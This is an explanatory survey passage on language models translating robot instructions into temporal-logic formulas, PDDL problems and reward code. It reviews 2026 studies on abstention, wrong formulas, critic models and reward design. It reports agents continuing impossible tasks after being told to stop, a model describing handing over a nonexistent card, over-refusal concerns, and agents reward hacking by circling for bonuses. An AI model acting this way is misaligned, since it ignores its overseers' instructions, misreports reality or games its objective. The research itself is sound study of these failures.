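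In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) showed models photographs from robotics datasets, each with an instruction that the robot should not carry out as given, and asked what the robot would do. The models replied with plans in ordinary language, not formal goals. The standard prompt described the robot's abilities but did not mention refusing.

When the requested object was missing from the picture, GPT-5.4 declined only 10% of the time, compared with 32% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 (a model built for robots) and 59% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, at 75%. In one failure, GPT-5.4 described picking up a red card that did not exist and handing it over.

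Yeke and colleagues then added a passage to the prompt that described abstention as valid and expected and listed situations that call for it. On 1,000 instructions with various faults, the share of refusals rose from 15% to 88% for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 18% to 91% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. This suggests that much of the original failure came from the prompt rather than an inability to see the problem. But every instruction in the test called for a refusal, so a robot that refused everything would have scored 100%. Balyo and colleagues' test is smaller but more informative about excessive refusal, because it included expressible goals that a translator should not have declined.

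### How far permission helps newer models

Some agents continue with impossible tasks even when the prompt allows them to stop. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, took tasks that agents had solved with software tools and removed the tools that every successful run had used. This produced 1,036 tasks, and human checkers confirmed that about 95% of a sample were impossible. The prompt told each model to assess feasibility first, reply "STOP" if a tool was missing, and avoid workarounds. GPT-5.5 still continued on 23.5% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 54.6% and the small Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%.

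Qwen3.5-122B continued on 57.8% of the impossible tasks when it worked alone, but on only 2.6% when it only planned and GPT-OSS-120B carried out the plans. Cheng and colleagues think the rate fell because a planner has to list the abilities a task needs before any tool is used, which reveals missing abilities early. A translator could do the same by listing the objects and actions an instruction requires before it writes the goal. However, the researchers tested these pairings only on the impossible tasks, so nobody knows how many possible tasks the planner would have stopped.

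Longer reasoning gives a model more chance to notice that something is missing, but also to find a way around it, and its measured effects are mixed. In Cheng and colleagues' test, it lowered the rates of two mid-sized Qwen3.5 models by about 15 percentage points but made the largest one slightly worse. In Yeke and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 Mini declined 13% of requests for missing objects with no extra reasoning and 5% at the highest setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse with reasoning in HEAL, where its object rate under contradiction rose from 18% to 36%.

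Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested whether agents attempt tasks they should decline and whether they refuse tasks they could do. They built 263 pairs of tasks for agents that use software tools. One task in each pair is possible, and the other has a single change that means the agent should decline or ask for clarification. An agent earns credit only if it handles both tasks in a pair correctly, so an agent that always acts scores zero, as does one that always refuses.

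The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. Tasks with a missing tool, the closest match to an inexpressible goal, were the easiest of the eight types. Models averaged 67% on them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 97%. When the evidence conflicted, models averaged only 28%. A translator built on one of the stronger 2026 models may therefore be fairly good at declining a request when the needed action is plainly missing from its list, but less good at stopping for problems that appear only after work has begun. In 74% of the failures on tasks with such problems, the agent carried on after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped it.

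## Formal goals that are valid but wrong

A language model can translate an instruction into the wrong formal goal even when the task is possible. In a formal language, moving one bracket can change which behaviour counts as success.

Take the instruction "go to the dock, and after that stay out of the lab". A faithful formula is

F (dock ∧ G ¬lab)

which means that at some moment the robot is at the dock, and from that moment on it is never in the lab. Two other formulas look almost the same:

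F dock ∧ F G ¬lab

F dock ∧ G ¬lab

The formula with F G requires the robot to reach the dock at some point and to stay out of the lab permanently from some point on, but it doesn't specify how the two times are related. The formula with a plain G bans the lab from the start. The table shows which routes satisfy each formula, assuming the robot stays in the last place on the route forever.

| Route | F (dock ∧ G ¬lab) | F dock ∧ F G ¬lab | F dock ∧ G ¬lab |
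|---|---|---|---|
| hall, dock, hall, hall… | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| dock, lab, hall, hall… | No | Yes | No |
| lab, dock, hall, hall… | Yes | Yes | No |
| dock, lab, dock, hall, hall… | Yes | Yes | No |

Every route that satisfies the faithful formula also satisfies the F G version, so a planner that can do the right task can always do this one. If the robot has nothing else to do, it will probably drive to the dock and stop, which happens to be correct. The mistake shows up when the robot has a later errand, such as a delivery to a room beyond the lab, because the shortest route goes through the lab and the F G version allows it.

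Banning the lab from the start causes the opposite problem. A robot that begins in the lab has already broken the rule, and if the only way to the dock is through the lab, no route is allowed. If there is another route, the planner will find a plan, but the robot may take a long detour for no reason.

The last row of the table shows that even the faithful formula depends on how one reads the sentence. That formula lets the robot visit the dock, enter the lab and return to the dock, because the ban on entering the lab has to begin at only one of the visits. If the person meant the first visit, the formula should be F dock ∧ G (dock → G ¬lab).

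Software can detect these differences if it has the correct formula to compare against. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) test whether two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent by checking that no behaviour satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ or ψ ∧ ¬φ. The route dock, lab, hall, hall… satisfies the F G version but not the faithful one, so the two are not equivalent. A deployed system has no correct formula to compare against. It can still check that a formula is satisfiable (some behaviour meets it) and non-trivial (some behaviour doesn't), but all three dock formulas pass both checks.

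### How often models get temporal logic wrong

Quansah and Bonnah trained a three-billion-parameter translator on requirements from 13 fields, including aerospace and medical devices. On requirements held back for testing, 93.7% of its formulas were well-formed, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference. Checks for syntax, satisfiability and triviality caught 28.4% of the wrong outputs. The other 71.6% passed, so over half of all its outputs were valid formulas that differed in meaning from the reference.

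The researchers examined 100 of these undetected errors by hand. In 41%, an operator covered too much or too little of the formula, as in both dock mistakes. Another 28% came from confusing similar operators, such as "until" and "weak until", which doesn't require the second event ever to happen. Wrong, missing or invented propositions accounted for 17%. General-purpose models from 2024 did worse than the trained system. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five examples in its prompt, matched the reference 15.4% of the time.

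Newer models do much better on a different test. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) took 15 requirements from real software documents and asked each of six models for five independent translations of every requirement. They judged all 450 formulas by hand and accepted any formula with the right meaning, even if it differed from their own.

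| Model | Correct on a single attempt | Requirements with at least one correct formula in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 14 of 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 14 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 13 of 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 14 of 15 |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 69% | 14 of 15 |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 13 of 15 |

About a quarter of the formulas were wrong, but the researchers recorded only two cases of incorrect syntax. The most common fault was leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases). In 29 cases the model defined a proposition badly, for instance by packing several conditions into one. In 23 cases the formula could be true while the system violated the requirement, and in 18 it lacked a temporal operator. Some formulas had more than one fault.

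One requirement accounts for a good share of the failures. It allows a manual override except under two conditions, abbreviated EMCON and HERO. GPT-5 mini wrote

G ((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

where a means that an automatic mode is active, e and h stand for the two conditions, p means that the override is permitted, and X means "at the next step". When EMCON is active, the left side is false, and an implication with a false left side is true whatever the right side says. The formula therefore places no restriction on the override in exactly the cases where the requirement forbids it. A formula that does forbid it would put the conditions on the left, as in G ((e ∨ h) → ¬p).

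Only 17% of attempts at this requirement were correct, and four of the six models failed all five times. Asking the same model again does little to fix an error this consistent. Models also did badly on a requirement that one caller may talk while everyone else only listens. Only 27% of attempts were correct, because models often wrote the rule for the talker and left out the one for the listeners, or the other way round. All 30 attempts were correct for a requirement to retry a failed setup until one of several things happens. The researchers had rated it as hard, but its wording maps almost directly onto the "until" operator.

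The jump from 28% to 83% doesn't show progress between models, because the two studies tested them differently. Quansah and Bonnah compared each output with a single reference formula, using propositions defined in advance, and some of their formulas were deeply nested. Newcomb and Ochoa let the models define their own propositions and used human judgement, on only 15 requirements. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly warns about comparing LTL scores with PDDL scores. It also reports that the score of one LTL tool, nl2spec, rose from 44.4% to 86.1% when a user helped to resolve ambiguities, so much of the difficulty can come from ambiguity in the original sentence.

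Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGuard*, give a short example of such a sentence: "every request is followed by a grant". The grant might have to come in the same step, in the next step or at any later time:

- G (request → grant)
- G (request → X grant)
- G (request → X F grant)

A benchmark that stores only one of these readings as the answer will mark the others wrong, even though they are also reasonable. Some of the mismatches Quansah and Bonnah counted may be reasonable readings that were marked wrong.

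### Missing facts and missing targets in PDDL

A translator that writes a whole PDDL problem file must get the starting facts right as well as the goal. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery problem in which the model correctly declares the package, the truck, the starting place and the destination, but leaves out the connection between two locations. The file parses, but the truck cannot move, so the planner finds no plan.

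That omission is easy to notice because the plan needed the missing fact. An omitted obstacle is harder to notice. PDDL treats any fact not listed in the starting state as false. Suppose a user says that the corridor is blocked and asks for the red box to go to storage by another route. If the translator leaves out `(blocked corridor)`, the planner will treat the corridor as open and send the robot down it. This error makes the problem easier to solve, so checking whether the planner can find a plan will never detect the error.

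Jiang and colleagues send the planner's error messages back to the model, which makes a small edit so that the problem can be solved. This works well if the road exists and the model left it out. But if there is no road, the same feedback could lead the model to add one. Their test could not show this, because they kept only problems that a planner could solve.

PDDL 2.1, an extension of the language, adds numbers and durations. It also lets a problem name a quantity to minimise or maximise, which creates another place for a mistake. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, give the case of a rover that must take a soil sample, send the results to a lander and recharge as few times as possible. GPT-4.1 mini wrote a correct goal for the sample but omitted the line

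`(:metric minimize (recharges))`

Without the requirement to minimize recharging, every plan that delivers the data is equally acceptable, however often the rover recharges. Changing `minimize` to `maximize` would make the plans with the most recharging the best.

### Planetarium and its equivalence test

Zuo and colleagues built the Planetarium benchmark in 2024 to measure separately whether a generated problem is parseable, solvable and correct. It contains 145,918 pairs of descriptions and PDDL problems from three standard domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

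Comparing two files line by line doesn't work, because people can write the same problem in many ways. Zuo and colleagues compare graphs instead.

1. The program turns each file into one graph for the starting state and one for the goal. Every object is a node and every fact is a node, with labelled links from each fact to the objects it mentions.
2. It adds to each goal any fact that must be true whenever that goal is achieved.
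3. It joins the start and goal graphs of each problem, then looks for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the two problems identical.

Suppose there are only two blocks and the goal is `(on b1 b2)`. Then b2 must be on the table, b1 must have nothing on top of it, and the robot's hand must be empty, since there is no other block. A goal that lists all four facts is therefore equivalent to the short one. If there were a third block, the robot might still be holding it, so adding `(arm-empty)` would change the task.

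Some descriptions, such as "make a tower of three blocks", don't specify which objects to use. For these, the program compares the starts and the goals separately, so that a tower of any three blocks is accepted.

Of the problems GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% were parseable and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. This gap became the standard example of why finding a plan doesn't show that the problem was translated correctly. The gap is partly due to notation, because the models often added object types to domains that have none. Scores rose sharply when the researchers ignored types.

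The figure is also out of date. When Rosa and colleagues ran newer models on about 60 Planetarium problems, 93% of GPT-5.5's first attempts and 97% of Claude Opus 4.7's were equivalent to the reference.

### Accepting a problem without an answer key

A deployed system has no reference problem, so Rosa and colleagues tested a loop that does without one. A language model receives the description and the domain file and writes a problem. The system then runs a series of checks:

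- a parser reads the file
- a program confirms that the file declares every object and uses the domain's facts and types correctly
- a planner looks for a plan, and a separate validator confirms that the plan works for the generated problem
- a language model acting as a critic compares the problem with the original description

The system accepts the problem only if it passes every check. Otherwise it sends the model the faults, the previous draft and a request for the smallest repair. The loop stops after three attempts in total, or earlier if a new draft is identical to the last one.

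After each run, the researchers compared the final problem with a reference that the loop had never seen. They used Planetarium's test, where it was available, to check whether the two had the same meaning. They also compared structure, requiring the same objects, starting facts, goal and optimisation target but allowing renamed objects and changes of order. The table gives the share accepted and then the share that matched, for prompts that included one worked example from the same domain.

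| Problems | Comparison | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | Meaning | 58% / 42% | 98% / 98% | 100% / 100% |
| Depots, logistics and satellites | Structure | 48% / 65% | 100% / 98% | 100% / 67% |
| Numeric and temporal (PDDL 2.1) | Structure | 73.3% / 6.7% | 96.7% / 13.3% | 100% / 21.7% |

On the numeric and temporal problems, the loop accepted almost everything the newer models wrote, but at most about a fifth of it matched the reference. A structural mismatch is not necessarily an error, because a file will fail the comparison if it states a harmless extra fact or lists only part of a goal when the rest follows automatically.

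When Opus 4.7 worked without an example on Planetarium, all 60 of its final problems had the same meaning as the reference, but only 77% matched it structurally. A structural comparison alone would have marked the other 14 as wrong. Rosa and colleagues had no test of meaning for the numeric and temporal problems, so nobody knows how many of those mismatches change the task. Some do, since the researchers list missing optimisation targets and incomplete starting numbers among the typical errors.

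### How far to trust the critic

The critic is the only part of the loop that compares the problem with what the person said. To see how well it worked, Rosa and colleagues judged for themselves whether each of 24 outputs from the GPT-4.1 mini runs was faithful to the description.

| | Humans judged it faithful | Humans judged it unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Critic accepted | 9 | 3 |
| Critic rejected | 8 | 4 |

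The critic's verdict matched the human judgement in 13 of the 24 cases. A critic that accepted everything would have matched it in 17. The sample is small, and the researchers chose it to cover different kinds of case, so the true error rates could be quite different. But this critic was clearly not a reliable test of faithfulness. It accepted the rover problem without the recharging target, and it rejected a correct problem on the grounds that a crate resting on another crate could not be "clear", although "clear" only means that nothing is on top of the crate.

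Wrong rejections can make the results worse, because each one sends a correct problem back for repair. On the depot, logistics and satellite problems, the share of GPT-4.1 mini's outputs that matched the reference fell from 72% to 65% during the repair loop. Without the worked example, it fell from 67% to 57%.

In the runs with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the critic accepted at least 96% of the final problems in every setting. Rosa and colleagues did not audit those verdicts. The critic is prompted to accept by default when all the automatic checks succeed, unless it finds a concrete contradiction or omission, so one would expect a high acceptance rate whether or not the problems are faithful.

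A stronger model is not always a better judge. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) tested language models as judges of formulas about what groups of agents can bring about. The strongest proprietary models were the least reliable. They rejected faithful formulas that differed in form from the reference, sometimes including formulas they had written themselves. The open model Llama-3.3-70B agreed most closely with human experts.

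### Running the plan instead

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of mismatched references by running each plan in a simulator that has the correct rules. Its task is harder because the model must write both the domain file and the problem file. The model may revise both repeatedly, using feedback from a parser, a planner and another language model, but it has no access to the simulator. The table shows the outcomes of 106 problems for four of the models.

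| Model | Solved the real task | Plan failed in the simulator | No plan found | Invalid syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65 | 31 | 2 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56 | 21 | 3 | 26 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 11 | 49 | 1 | 45 |

Of the 118 failures with valid syntax, 110 still produced a plan. By this stage the models had used the planner's feedback to fix most of the unsolvable files, so the remaining errors were mostly ones a planner could not detect. In a typical example, a task about moving coloured rings between pegs, the models often left out the rule that a ring cannot move while another ring is on top of it, and the planner then produced plans that broke this rule.

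Running a plan tests only the one the planner chose. A robot with the formula F dock ∧ F G ¬lab would pass if it drove to the dock and stopped there. The mistake would appear only if the simulator included an errand beyond the lab.

Errors of this kind seem to be much rarer when the model has less to write. In the test by Balyo and colleagues, where the model wrote only the goal, the reported scores imply about five valid but wrong goals in 270 attempts at expressible requests. The prompt also asked for short, simple goals, because earlier versions had led the models to write convoluted ones that were often incorrect. Each test problem came with its starting facts already written, so the model could not omit facts such as a blocked corridor.

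## Reward functions written by language models

A logical goal only separates acceptable plans from unacceptable ones, while a reward function scores every step. So a translator that writes reward code has to get the size of each reward right, as well as the conditions for giving it.

### From a task description to a trained agent

The process usually has four steps.

1. The translator receives the task description and a list of the variables its code may read, such as the robot's position and what it is carrying. Some systems supply the simulator's source code instead.
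2. It picks variables that seem to indicate progress and writes a term for each one. If no variable matches what the person asked for, it has to use a stand-in.
3. It chooses a weight for each term, usually before the agent has attempted the task.
4. Software checks that the code runs, and the agent then trains with the code scoring every step.

Training tends to magnify mistakes in a reward function. The agent varies its behaviour and repeats whatever scores higher, and the learning algorithm has no access to the instruction. If one term rewards something the person didn't want, attempts that happen to do it score well, so the agent does it more often and gets better at it. Over thousands of episodes, the agent in effect searches the code for its weakest term. Many of these terms are *shaping* rewards, which encourage progress before the task is finished. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning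 on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each added shaping component gives the agent something new to exploit.

### How a bonus of 0.02 can ruin a task

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang et al., 2026) describes a typical case. In a grid world called DoorKey-8×8, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. One reward function written by a language model added 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles collecting the bonus and reached the goal in only about 5% of attempts. The researchers call this *reward flooding*.

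The bonus looks tiny beside a final reward of 1. But suppose that every step earns 0.02, that reaching the goal ends the episode, and that the discount factor is 0.99, so each reward counts for 1% less with every step of delay. An agent that reaches the goal on its 50th step collects

0.02 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) / (1 − 0.99) + 0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 0.79 + 0.61 = 1.40

while an agent that circles for 500 steps collects

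0.02 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 1.99

Circling earns more reward because reaching the goal ends the per-step bonuses. An agent standing next to the goal can take the final reward of 1 or keep walking forever, which is worth 0.02 × 0.99 / 0.01 = 1.98. At this discount, finishing is better only if the bonus is below about 0.0101 per step. A reviewer could easily approve 0.02, since rewarding forward movement seems sensible and the code doesn't show the threshold.

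### Eureka and the fitness function

One way to catch such mistakes is to train agents on many candidate rewards and see which agent does best. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) made this approach well known. Its system gave GPT-4 a task description and the parts of the simulator's source code that define what the reward can read. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate rewards, and the system trained an agent on each. A *fitness function* then scored the trained agents on the task itself. GPT-4 received the best candidate, along with a summary of how the value of each of its terms had changed during training, and wrote 16 new versions. Each search ran for five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task.

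Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Removing the training summaries lowered the average score on one group of tasks by 28.6%.

A search like this can reject a flooded reward, because an agent that walks in circles gets a low fitness score, but it cannot correct a mistake in the fitness function. Eureka's benchmarks came with fitness functions written by people. A person who tells a robot to put a red box in storage supplies no such function, and whoever writes one has to do the hard part of the translation, which is deciding what counts as success.

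In a few cases, Eureka's rewards tended to be high where the human-written ones were low, yet the agents trained on them scored much better. Ma, Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model discovered counterintuitive design principles. They may be right, since human rewards for hard tasks are often poor. But the same pattern could appear if the human reward included something that the fitness function left out, such as moving gently. Either way, a reviewer cannot judge a generated reward just by how closely it resembles an expert's.

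A fitness function can also hide a large failure. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) used the best driving reward from their search to train a simulated car from scratch in a new setting with heavier traffic. Their hand-written fitness function gave the car 0.68 and a human driver 0.75, but the human completed all 1,000 steps of the drive, while the car's drives ended after 135 steps on average.

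Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, had a language model write the fitness measure as well as the reward. Three separately generated evaluators voted on the best candidate in each round. On all five tasks, the reward from an average run did worse than the simulator's default reward, as did Eureka's. The best of ten runs beat the default on three tasks, but the researchers identified the best run with metrics they had written themselves. A user without such metrics would not know which of the ten to keep. The model may also misread the instruction in the same way when writing both the reward and the measure, in which case the vote would favor rewards that contain the mistake.

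### How often a single attempt works

Wang and colleagues tested generated rewards on nine grid-world and four continuous-control tasks. The grid worlds already provided a correct reward for finishing, so the translator, Claude Haiku 4.5, only had to add shaping. The table shows the success rate at the end of training for six of the grid-world tasks, averaged over ten runs each.

| Task | No shaping | One attempt by the model | After refinement | Human-written shaping |
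|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Without shaping, the agent in DoorKey-8×8 rarely reached the goal, so it had little to learn from, and a single generated reward function improved its performance a great deal on average. On LavaGap, where the agent often succeeded without shaping, the generated reward function made its performance worse.

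The average for DoorKey-8×8 also obscures an almost all-or-nothing result. Whether the agent learned the task depended almost entirely on which version of the code the model wrote. When the researchers trained agents on ten different functions from the same model, the success rate had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 when they trained ten times on a single function.

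Besides flooding, the researchers often found errors in how the functions used the interface. In these grid worlds, for example, action 0 means "turn left", but some functions treated the action numbers as compass directions. Such code can run without an error but reward the wrong movement. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent.

### Whether refinement deserves the credit

To refine a reward function, Wang and colleagues trained an agent on it for 500 episodes, then showed the model its code, the success rate, the average reward and any warnings from automatic rules. The model could revise its code up to three times. In one DoorKey-8×8 run, the first draft rewarded the agent for every step it held the key, and the agent succeeded in 29% of attempts. The model removed that bonus, and after further revisions and full training the agent succeeded 99% of the time.

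However, the prompts for refinement contained a list of common mistakes that the one-attempt prompt lacked. When the researchers removed both the list and the warnings and gave the model only the numbers, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Putting the list back without the warnings raised it to 87.6% and 70.7%. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from telling the model what to avoid.

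In a stricter test, every model received a full description of the interface and advice on the known mistakes before writing its first draft. Refinement then started from that draft.

| Model | DoorKey-8×8, one attempt | DoorKey-8×8, refined | KeyCorridor, one attempt | KeyCorridor, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
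| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With only ten runs per cell and such variable results, the test could easily have missed a real benefit, most plausibly for Opus 5 on KeyCorridor. In a simpler method with the same budget, Haiku wrote two drafts and revised the better one twice using only the numbers, and an agent then trained fully on the best of the four. This method averaged 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, both higher than Haiku's refined scores, but not significantly.

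The easiest improvement seems to be a better first prompt. When the prompt included the full interface description, none of the accepted functions used an invalid action number or an undocumented variable, so much of the earlier misunderstanding probably came from the original prompt.

### False alarms from the reward-hacking detector

One of the automatic rules flags reward hacking, which means collecting reward without doing the task, when the average reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. This would catch the agent walking in circles, but it can also flag an agent that is learning well. In one revised function, the bonuses for picking up the key and opening the door were 0.5 each. An agent that reliably did both but had not yet found the goal would earn 1.0 with no successes, so the rule would flag it for hacking.

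Success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100% with the detector off, which Wang and colleagues interpret as evidence of false alarms. But each figure comes from only three runs, and the unchanged system scored between 35% and 87% on the same task in their other tests, so chance could explain much of the difference.

The evidence from two simulated running and hopping tasks is clearer. These tasks have no success condition, so the recorded success rate was always zero, while the average reward was around 2,000. The detector raised a false alarm in every round, and the model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. A rule based on reward trends stopped the false alarms but didn't clearly improve the agents.

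The rule also needs a correct success signal, which the grid worlds provided. If the translator had written the success condition as well and named the blue box instead of the red one, the agent would have earned a high reward and a high success rate, and the rule would have given no warning.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

There is a way to add shaping that cannot make circling the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a *potential* Φ(s), a number that estimates how promising each state s is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

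F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted extras add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every term in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If Φ is zero in every state where an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent's choices don't affect where it starts, so shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

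One unfaithful reward for the red-box task, described earlier, gave the agent a point each time it lifted the box, so the agent repeatedly lifted and dropped it. Suppose instead that Φ is 1 while the gripper holds the box and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. Lifting the box gives a reward of 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. Dropping it on the next step gives 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.99, so the cycle's total reward is zero.

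*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the condition on final states matters. If an episode could end after 50 steps with the box still in the gripper and Φ still at 1, the agent would keep an extra reward of 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61 even though it never delivered the box.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward is safe in general, apart from rescaling the original. Rewards from Eureka and from the tests by Wang and colleagues do not have to take this form, so they have no such guarantee.

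*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses a language model's judgement as the potential. The model splits a task into subgoals and scores the agent's progress on the current one from 0 to 1. The researchers argue that even badly wrong scores can only slow learning down. In a three-state test problem, the best policy stayed the same even with potentials 10 to 20 times as large as the task's own reward.

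But their proof has a gap when the subgoal changes. Their formula scores both the old state and the new one against the current subgoal g. If the agent then moves on to subgoal g′, the next step subtracts Φ(s′, g′), although only Φ(s′, g) would cancel the earlier term. The agent keeps the difference, discounted:

Φ(s′, g) − Φ(s′, g′)

When an agent finishes "pick up the key" and moves on to "open the door", the first score may be near 1 and the second near 0, so the agent keeps almost a full point for completing the subgoal. It could then earn reward for completing subgoals that the task doesn't need. In a separate test of the planner, the average plan had eight subgoals, and about five of them matched nothing in the researchers' own list. The three-state problem had no subgoals, so it could not reveal this flaw. Scoring the new state against the new subgoal would fix it.

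Even with that repair, the guarantee is only that shaping preserves the optimal policies of the underlying reward. If the translator also wrote that reward and named the wrong box, potential-based shaping would help the agent learn to deliver the wrong box.

### When to compare candidate rewards

Searches like Eureka's rely on a short period of training to reveal which reward is best. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *RHYVE*, using a simulated robot arm that has to open a cabinet. Their method, RHyVE, pauses training at a checkpoint and makes identical copies of the partly trained agent. It then trains each copy briefly on a different reward and scores them all with the same measure of success. Starting from identical copies removes differences caused by a lucky or unlucky start.

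The researchers compared three hand-structured rewards, here labelled A, B and C. They called a result reliable if the same reward won at least 75% of repeated comparisons by a clear margin. The table shows the most frequent winner.

| Checkpoint | 50 updates per copy | 100 updates | 200 updates | 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | A | A | A | A |
| 1,000 | B | C | C (reliable) | C (reliable) |
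| 1,500 | B (reliable) | B (reliable) | C | C (reliable) |
| 2,000 | B | B | C | C |

At the earliest checkpoint, reward A won most often, but by small margins and in at most three quarters of the repeats. A weak agent may never reach situations where the rewards differ, so a comparison at that stage is weak evidence about the rewards. A search that kept only the early winner would have discarded both rewards that won later.

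Wu and colleagues conclude that rankings become informative once the agent is competent enough, but the table only partly supports this. At checkpoint 1,500, B reliably won in the shorter comparisons and C in the longest. At checkpoint 2,000, no comparison met the standard. The winner depended on how long each copy trained as well as on how capable the agent was.

The researchers also trained agents on an early reward before switching to a later one. Compared with using the later reward throughout, average peak success rose from 0.215 to 0.389 and final success from 0.022 to 0.163. Results varied so much over the eight runs that the difference in peak success was not statistically significant. With rewards written by a language model, the same schedule raised peak success from 0.145 to 0.207 for one set of candidates and from 0.211 to 0.639 for another.

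### People as judges of the trained agent

People can also check a reward by watching what the agent learned. Ma, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a fitness function may not match what people want, and they tried replacing the automatic summaries with written human feedback on how a simulated humanoid ran. The resulting agent ran a little slower but more stably. A large majority of 20 people who had not worked on the system compared videos and preferred this agent to the one trained on Eureka's original best reward.

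Hazra and colleagues used human judgement throughout the search. They argue that anyone able to write a good fitness function could probably write a good reward function, but that people can often recognise good driving without being able to define it. Evaluators watched pairs of clips lasting 30 to 40 seconds, chose the better one and ticked boxes for what they liked or wanted improved. The system converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players, and GPT-4 revised or combined the highly rated reward functions.

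New evaluators then compared the final agents in driving, humanoid running and opening a door with a robotic hand. In each task, they rated agents from searches guided by human feedback above agents from otherwise identical searches guided by a hand-written fitness function. By the usual Elo formula, the rating gaps mean that agents from the human-guided searches would win 57% to 67% of direct comparisons. The researchers ran each search with only two random seeds, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

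These evaluators could spot a car that drove badly even if its reward and fitness score were both high, which no check of the code alone can do. But they could judge only what appeared in the clips, so a reward that causes dangerous behaviour once in a thousand drives would probably pass. The method also takes a lot of labour and computation. Each round needed ten people to judge 20 pairs each and, for the driving task, about 50 hours of training on 16 high-end graphics processors. Someone who wants a robot to do a single simple task, such as moving a box, is unlikely to run seven such rounds.

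## Biases and assumptions the model adds to an instruction

Even a model that translates every word of an instruction correctly has to fill in details the instruction leaves out. Dicke points out that research prompts often spell out the robot's role and skills, whereas people normally say something like "could you grab my water bottle from the kitchen". That request doesn't specify which bottle is theirs or whether to fill it first.

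An instruction is *underspecified* if it leaves any detail open, as nearly every instruction does, and *ambiguous* if the open details matter. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call a request ambiguous if more than one solution fits it. They describe the user by the smallest set of preferences that leaves a single solution. Any reasonable choice will do for details these preferences don't cover. For example, someone who asks for a glass of water may care that it is cold but not which glass it comes in.

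A language model fills gaps in an instruction with whatever its training text makes most likely. These assumptions work well for typical homes and people, but less well for others.

### Which juice, which cupboard, which plate

Sometimes a phrase could refer to several things. In *OntoPlan* (2026), a user asked a household robot for the new juice, and the building contained one juice in a kitchen and another in a bathroom. A translator could write either into the goal, and a planner would accept it. It could also write

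`(:goal (exists (?j - juice) (in ?j living_room)))`

which is true once any juice is in the living room. But that only passes the choice to the planner, which will probably fetch whichever juice is closer. In another example, a user wanted a vase taken to "my bedroom" in a building with four bedrooms. The robot succeeded when the user answered its question, but failed when it received a fixed automatic reply.

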